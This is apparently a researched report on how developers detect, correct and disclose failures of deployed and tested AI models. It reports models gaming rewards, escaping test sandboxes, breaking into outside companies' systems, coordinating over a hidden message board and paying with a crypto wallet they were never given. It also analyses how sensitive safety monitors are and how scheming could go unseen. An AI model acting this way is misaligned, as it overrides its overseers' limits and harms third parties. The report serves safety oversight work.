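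Terra held out better than the other three commercial models in the study. Few real users are this persistent, and giving in to an argument is different from offering unprompted praise, so OpenAI can't use these figures to estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem. But the model would have scored perfectly on a five-turn test on stereotypes.

So the correction seems to have worked for the blatant flattery of April 2025 but much less well for the general tendency to please. The promise about release notes was easier to keep. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describes release notes that cover changes as small as better pacing and fewer bullet points.

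### Anthropic's serving bugs

OpenAI's test gave a clear but misleading result. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had less clear evidence to work with, because users complained that Claude had got worse but their complaints formed no pattern. The cause was three bugs in the systems that run the model, which retraining would not have fixed. The case is still relevant to training decisions because a developer looking for the effects of a training change depends on the same complaints, evaluations and logs.

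Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first bug to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which were set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much larger share of their requests misrouted than average.

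Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A change to the code that picks each token exposed a fault in a compiler (software that translates code for the chips), which sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. A workaround had hidden that fault since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

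Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

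Some invented numbers show why the routing bug was hard to detect. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 2% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.008%, and if 16% do, it rises to 1.16%. By the earlier formula, detecting the smaller rise would take about 25 million answers per group. If the engineers split the complaints by type of server, they are comparing 2% with 1%, which takes only about 2,400 answers per group. Google's engineers plot each version separately for the same reason, but splitting by server requires someone to suspect that the servers matter.

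Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the failures they needed to reproduce. Loosening the rules would have helped them, but more staff would have read private conversations. Anthropic instead promised better tools for investigating the feedback users send, and more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live systems.

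InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and was relying on more evaluations instead. His criticism is fair for serving faults, because engineers can check a server against another that runs the same weights correctly. They have no such reference for a newly trained model, because its answers are supposed to differ from the old model's.

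In spring 2026, users again noticed problems before evaluations detected them, after three product changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons and lasted 34 days. A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and a system prompt instruction to write less lasted four. Staff use did not reveal the problems at first, partly because many employees were running a different build from the public one.

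Anthropic traced the damage from the system prompt by removing its lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It has since promised to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, and to wait for a period before each expansion.

### What a developer can do once it finds a fault

OpenAI used a prompt change and a rollback in April 2025, but developers have other options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of them in *Deployment corrections*, written with catastrophic risks in mind. A developer can block particular users or serve only approved ones, limit how often people use the model, remove features or filter the model's output, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, as in one of their scenarios, where a company lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone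 except approved customers such as emergency services.

| Correction | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt change | Hours | Weaker effect than retraining |
| Restriction on users, features or uses | Fast if the controls already exist | The fault remains wherever the model still runs |
| Rollback | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | The old version may have the fault too |
| Withdrawal | Fast if few customers depend on the model | Breaks products built on the model |
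| Retraining | 15 weeks from HH to GPT-5 | People keep using the faulty or restricted model meanwhile |

Changing the system prompt is the quickest option, but it can also cause problems. The change that made Claude Code worse was only two short sentences, and it had passed several weeks of internal testing.

Withdrawing a model gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for many other products to rely on it. Shutting down an established model may break customers' software and drive those customers to a competitor, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallback systems and putting the right to restrict access into contracts beforehand. They also suggest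 withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. OpenAI faced a mild form of that choice with GG and kept it running.

All of these corrections depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. When people run published weights on their own machines, the developer can't refuse their requests or edit the system prompt. It can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but people have to choose to install it, and models fine-tuned from the original may keep the fault. A developer that intends to publish weights therefore has to run its canary on its own servers first, while it can still roll the model back.

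## Observation: what monitoring of deployed models finds

Users complain only when they notice that something is wrong, so a person whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy theory is unlikely to report it. To find such cases, the developer has to search production traffic, which means having people or programs read conversations that users may have thought were private.

### How a monitoring pipeline works

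The developer first decides how much traffic to read. A random sample takes few resources and gives a fair estimate of how common a behaviour is, but it will probably miss a failure that happens only a few times. The pipeline then removes personal details, labels or groups the transcripts, and sends the worrying ones to human reviewers. If the reviewers find a fault in the model, they have to report it to whoever runs the training.

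Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is an early monitoring system designed to find things nobody had thought to look for. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions, and a standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. A model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

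To protect users further, Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model deletes any summary that still contains private information. The researchers found no private information in the final clusters when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations. However, these protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries of this kind. In a test of accuracy on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct topic 94% of the time.

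The minimum cluster size also hides rare failures. With a minimum of 50 conversations and a sample of a million, Clio would discard any behaviour rarer than 1 in 20,000, even if it grouped every case correctly. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

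In that mode, Clio revealed a group of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no conversation broke the rules on its own. Anthropic also ran Clio on sessions in which Claude operated a computer, just after launching that ability in October 2024, because the company knew it could not list every risk in advance.

Clio can check other graders too. The researchers had a model score conversations for how concerning they were and compared the scores, cluster by cluster, with the alerts from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and that they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This is an easy way to find a grader's mistakes, although it can't reveal any that the scoring model shares.

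Most of what Anthropic published about Clio's safety work concerned misuse, so the company learned more about its users than about its training. Later systems monitor the model's own behavior more closely. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents checks whole sessions for signs of misalignment, and in August 2026 Anthropic described a real-time classifier for its test environments. If a model tries to break out of one, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

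### The route back to training

Anthropic uses similar monitoring on training runs, where the findings can most directly inform training decisions. It has been building these tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it did not detect until late in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed Mythos Preview leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned to do this in training environments whose prompts did mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from the earlier version of the model.

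Attribution was unusually easy here, because the notes pointed to the environments that had taught the habit.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and a person had to judge every one that the monitors flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Reviewers are likely to make this mistake when real failures are rare, because most of the alerts they see will be false.

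Anthropic then tested whether such faults could cause serious misbehaviour. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This comparison is much better evidence of cause than a pattern in live traffic, though it doesn't show that these faults caused any particular incident.

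A developer who penalises everything a monitor flags also risks teaching the model to evade the monitor while keeping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging such evasion.

### What zero alerts can show

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from its monitor of the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, by then based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought. SecurityBrief reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately pursues its own aims.

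If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there was about one moderate alert per 30,000 sessions. The rate in ordinary use must be lower, because many alerts came from staff trying to provoke misbehaviour.

The zero is harder to interpret. Suppose that K real incidents of the most serious kind occurred and that the monitor catches each one with probability s, its sensitivity. The chance of seeing no alerts at all is:

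(1 − s)ᴷ

| Sensitivity of the monitor | Largest number of real incidents that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The formula does not include the number of sessions. Reading ten times as many sessions without an alert lowers the upper bound on the *rate* of incidents, but not on the number the monitor has missed. If the monitor's sensitivity is zero, any number of incidents could occur without an alert. The formula also assumes that the monitor has a separate chance of catching each incident, which is optimistic because a model that has found one way of hiding something may use it every time.

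OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others that they had not reported. This is a sensible check of the monitor's sensitivity. If employees had reported 30 incidents (an invented number), catching all of them would show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity was above about 90% for incidents of that sort. But employees report what they notice, and a scheming model would try not to be noticed. The provoked cases are useful if they look enough like real incidents, because staff know the right answer in advance. OpenAI had no genuine case of scheming to test the monitor on.

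Another problem is that OpenAI's strongest model monitors agents built on the same or similar models, and a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI uses it anyway because it considers the strongest model the best at spotting trouble, and because older models also read the sessions. Five months without a top-level alert is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were not scheming often and openly, but weak evidence about scheming that was rarer or better hidden.

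### Harms that build up over many conversations

A grader can identify the mistake when an agent deletes the wrong files, but there may be no single reply to flag when a person becomes steadily more isolated or deluded over weeks of chatting. OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for signs of distress in March 2025, when strange emails about ChatGPT began to arrive. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published in late October of that year, estimated how many users showed such signs. OpenAI defined the signs with mental health experts and based the estimates on real traffic.

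OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. The company warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially. OpenAI published the estimates less than three months after it launched GPT-5, but 17 months after it launched GPT-4o, the model behind the emails.

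These figures estimate how many users are in trouble, not how often the model fails. Many people who are suicidal would be so without ChatGPT, and some of them may have received good answers. To learn about its training, OpenAI also has to grade the replies, as it did when it measured the effect of its October update. The weekly figures also don't measure how long anyone's trouble lasts. The number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year would be 560,000 if they were the same people every week and 29 million if they were different people each week. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, and it matters a great deal for deciding whether the chatbot is making people worse.

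In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider set of harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered when the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or when their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case of "reality distortion potential", for example, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.

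A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from none to severe and looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. The researchers then used Clio's method to summarise the patterns without anyone reading the conversations.

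| What the grader found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.33% |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a distorted view had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

At the published rate of 0.076%, a product with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day. Sampling error is small with 1.5 million conversations, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the graders. In tests against human labels, the first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, which means the true rates could be about a tenth higher. Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can still turn a moderate case into a severe one. If 1% of conversations were moderate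 (an invented figure) and the grader called one in 20 of those severe, these mistakes alone would add 0.05 percentage points, most of the published rate. The researchers regard the figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice don't necessarily go back and tell it.

Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily. In some of the worst conversations, it told users over dozens of exchanges that their suspicions of organised stalking were "CONFIRMED". In most of the clusters, the problem grew as the conversation went on. A test that stops after one reply would miss much of this, and a company's own staff might too. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

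User ratings would not have revealed it either. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. It was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the disempowering one. OpenAI had already encountered this problem with GPT-4o.

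The study appeared quickly, in January 2026, about a month after the conversations took place and four months after the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in roughly 60% of them. The researchers also graded older conversations that users had sent in as feedback. In those, the problem seemed to become more common after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Anthropic published that finding eight months after those releases, and it is only a correlation. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Replaying the same conversations through the older and newer models would help separate these explanations, at least for single replies.

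For privacy reasons, the researchers could look at only one conversation at a time. They could see a delusion grow within one very long chat, but they couldn't see someone ask for a little more guidance every week until they can't make a decision alone. Each of those conversations might rate as mild. A developer could find such people by linking conversations from the same account, but I suspect few users would welcome that.

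### What lies outside view

Monitoring covers only the traffic a developer keeps and is allowed to examine. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published results. Anthropic's safety runs include some business traffic, but exclude certain customers with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. If one of these customers is a bank and a model fails only on its internal documents, Anthropic will probably not find out until the bank reports the problem.

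Downloaded models are even harder to monitor. The developer can monitor its hosted version, but that traffic can be a poor guide to how people use downloaded copies, because they may choose to download a model for work they want to keep private.

Even a complete log doesn't record what happens after the conversation. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that evidence of a model's effects is scattered among the company hosting the model, the firm that builds a product on it, the users and the people affected. If a model screens job applications unfairly, the host may have the prompts and the employer knows whom it interviewed, but the rejected applicant may not know that an AI was involved. Stein and Dunlop wanted governments to make companies share this information, but warned that government scanning of people's chats would threaten political freedom.

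Some monitoring gaps are inside the developer's own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. When Anthropic learned in July 2026 that its models had got into real computer systems during security tests, it had been reviewing only a sample of most test transcripts, after the fact. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that should have been included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

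METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In March, OpenAI had put its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. The two figures describe different traffic at different times, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a coverage figure depends on which traffic a company counts. The missing sessions may also be the ones that matter, because OpenAI said in March that its small gap came mainly from bespoke and local setups, which are likely places for unusual failures.

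Graders don't cover every behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI had records of many conversations in which its model flattered users, but no count of them. Clustering is meant to help find such behaviour, but its usefulness depends on what the descriptions of the conversations include. If they record only what the user asked for, an honest review of a business plan and a gushing one end up in the same cluster. Sharma and colleagues' descriptions also covered Claude's behaviour, after they had decided which behaviour to study.

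### Outside checks

Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies that trained the models. An outsider can judge the method from a published account but has to take the transcripts on trust.

METR (2026), which has had a closer look than most, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The question came up again with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic argued in part that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that the company would probably stop the harm from misalignment it knew about. An appendix describes the internal monitoring meant to help stop that harm.

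Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them suspect that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

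The reason the risk is low affects whether the finding also holds for more capable models. If the risk is low because the monitoring is good, a somewhat more capable model may be safe too. But if it is low because the models can't do enough damage, the finding will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic would need better monitoring before then.

METR's review was fairly light. The three reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors, so their doubts about the monitoring are based on the company's own examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

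METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers still can't check that evidence themselves and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR did not train the models.

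## Incident reports: how failures become known beyond one developer

A developer whose own monitoring misses a failure may still learn of it through another company's report. In July 2026, after OpenAI published an account of a similar failure, Anthropic searched its records and discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, in one case as early as April. Both companies' failures occurred during tests of the models' hacking ability, outside public deployment, but they are still the clearest evidence so far that one developer's report can help another discover a failure it had missed.

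### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, to measure what the models could do. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the models got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

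The company's later technical report traces the problem back to training. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages, asking for a missing file. Others found the note and began using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to access the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

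On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, so OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know the message board existed or why it mattered. The agents were back online the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

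Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing their records, the two companies worked out whose agents were responsible.

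OpenAI therefore recognised its own part in the break-in nine days after it began, and 69 days after the first note on the message board. For about eight weeks of that time, someone at the company knew that agents were exchanging messages and getting online. Better detection would have helped, and so would reporting this to the people who could stop the tests.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it had recently added safeguards after pausing its long-running model, but neither covered these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident by then to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

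The investigation also found problems in training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. These findings suggest a link between training and the breach, but OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to what the model did later.

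The test was also flawed, because it included 198 tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and paused its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six had ended in break-ins at three organisations. A testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left internet access open, although the instructions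 told the models they had none.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have found out for a long time, because it normally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. By the earlier formula, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about 47%. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. A reviewer would then still have to recognise the break-in. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's report which old transcripts were worth reading in full and what to look for in them.

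This search missed some transcripts, including that of the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR. The next paragraphs describe two later disclosures, which are also in the table.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer recognised it | Developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
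| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | After 31 August |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Break-ins by Google's models | By July | By July | September |

The cryptocurrency payment comes from a public list of incidents that OpenAI started after the Hugging Face breach. A model under test found a wallet that nobody had given it, questioned whether it had permission and paid anyway. By mid-October the list had 19 entries. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

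Google's delay was different. Willison (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Google knew of its cases in July but said nothing until the newspaper asked. Google's reason was that its models had caused no harm and had stopped after identifying the target as a real company. If this is right, the models behaved better than some of Anthropic's, and other developers would have benefited from knowing that too.

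On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute described 19 actions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took in its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The next day Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting the Meta case first.

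Meta and Anthropic had both used Irregular as a testing partner, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that the same mistake by Irregular caused both companies' incidents. When developers share a supplier, a fault that one of them finds is quite likely to affect the others, so an early warning is especially useful, and the supplier is well placed to give it.

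### First reports can get the cause wrong

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they said in their reasoning that they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that description after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

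The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

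A developer that read only the July report might have checked its network settings and left its training unchanged. Anthropic says it made the stronger claim partly to publish quickly. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the July report was accurate about what had happened and other companies could act on that. But developers need to update their reports when they learn more about the cause, and readers need to notice the update.

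Even the longer investigation did not identify which training decision was responsible. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the training environments probably weren't rewarding it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, so Anthropic has partly corrected the problem without fully attributing it to a training decision.

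Developers can also turn each other's reports into tests. Anthropic built simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach and the UK institute's findings, and ran its own models through them. Before the summer, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real, but it now does so before each release. Without those reports, Anthropic might eventually have thought of this test, but only through an incident of its own or an unusually imaginative tester.

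### What the law requires

Three laws set up formal channels for reporting incidents at frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The table describes both state laws as enacted and includes New York's later amendments.

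| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California |
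| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after the provider becomes aware, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | None required | Reports are confidential; the state publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | The office publishes an annual report |

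The code's reporting deadlines are two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

These definitions fit the events of 2026 rather badly. The Hugging Face breach looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but the AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for the market. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach makes this exclusion harder to rely on. In California, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. That leaves the provision on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that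 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to fool the automated graders, but lawyers would have to determine whether that meets these conditions.

All three deadlines start when the developer knows about an incident, so they can't shorten the time it takes to find one. OpenAI published its account one day after recognising its role in the breach, and Anthropic published six days after finding its three incidents, so a 15-day deadline wouldn't have changed either date. Most of the delay in these cases came before discovery. Google's case is the exception, because a deadline might have cut the delay by about two months, but only if the law covered break-ins that caused no harm and required a public report.

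It can also be hard to say when a company becomes aware. One OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, but the people responsible for incidents understood its significance in July. If the reporting deadline runs from when one employee knows, companies have a reason to pass observations upwards quickly, but if it runs from a formal finding, they have a reason to take their time making one. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs without being required to, but a strict deadline could make a company slightly less willing to search old transcripts, since each discovery creates a duty to report.

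A duty to monitor would address detection more directly. The EU code takes a small step towards one by asking providers to consider looking for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In a letter released by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for tests of frontier models. The testing standards and containment requirements would do more than the disclosure duties to prevent or shorten an incident like OpenAI's.

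None of the three laws requires a developer to warn other developers. If OpenAI had reported the breach only to the authorities, Anthropic would have learned of it when a regulator decided to pass on a warning, or when the press found out. The disclosure that prompted Anthropic's search was voluntary and public.

The reports required by law also vary in how much they could reveal about training. California requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Reports under the EU code cover more, including an analysis of the root cause and any related near-misses, but they focus on the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and the safeguards that failed. A provider could describe all of these without mentioning the reward signal used in training.

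### Public registers

Two large public registers list AI failures. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, mostly links to news stories, which human editors group by event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them.

Both are useful for finding examples. A developer planning tests for a hiring tool can look up how earlier hiring tools went wrong. But both depend on what journalists and others have written, and automatic classification adds errors. The OECD's monitor has two entries from 6 August that appear to describe the same incident at Meta. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to another company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*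 (2026) reports that the event caused no damage. The summary of a third entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, describes break-ins at outside companies, but the monitor classifies it as a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

A more basic problem is that the registers count incidents but not usage. We can learn little about which of two chatbots is safer from ten reports about one and five about the other unless we know how much people used each. Waymo's crash rate was informative because the company published its miles as well as its crashes. No public register has equivalent figures for AI models, because only the developers and hosting companies know how many conversations or agent sessions took place.

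Anthropic's July report is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Another developer would instead want to know how often a model attacks a real system once it has open access to the internet. That rate was probably much higher, because the number of runs with open access was probably much smaller than 141,006.

The registers are also incomplete in a way that distorts trends. Monthly counts of entries would show a sudden rise in AI break-ins in late July and August, although the incidents behind those entries go back to January. Searching and disclosure increased that summer, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the behaviour itself increased.

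Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one search finds A incidents, another finds B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = A × B / C

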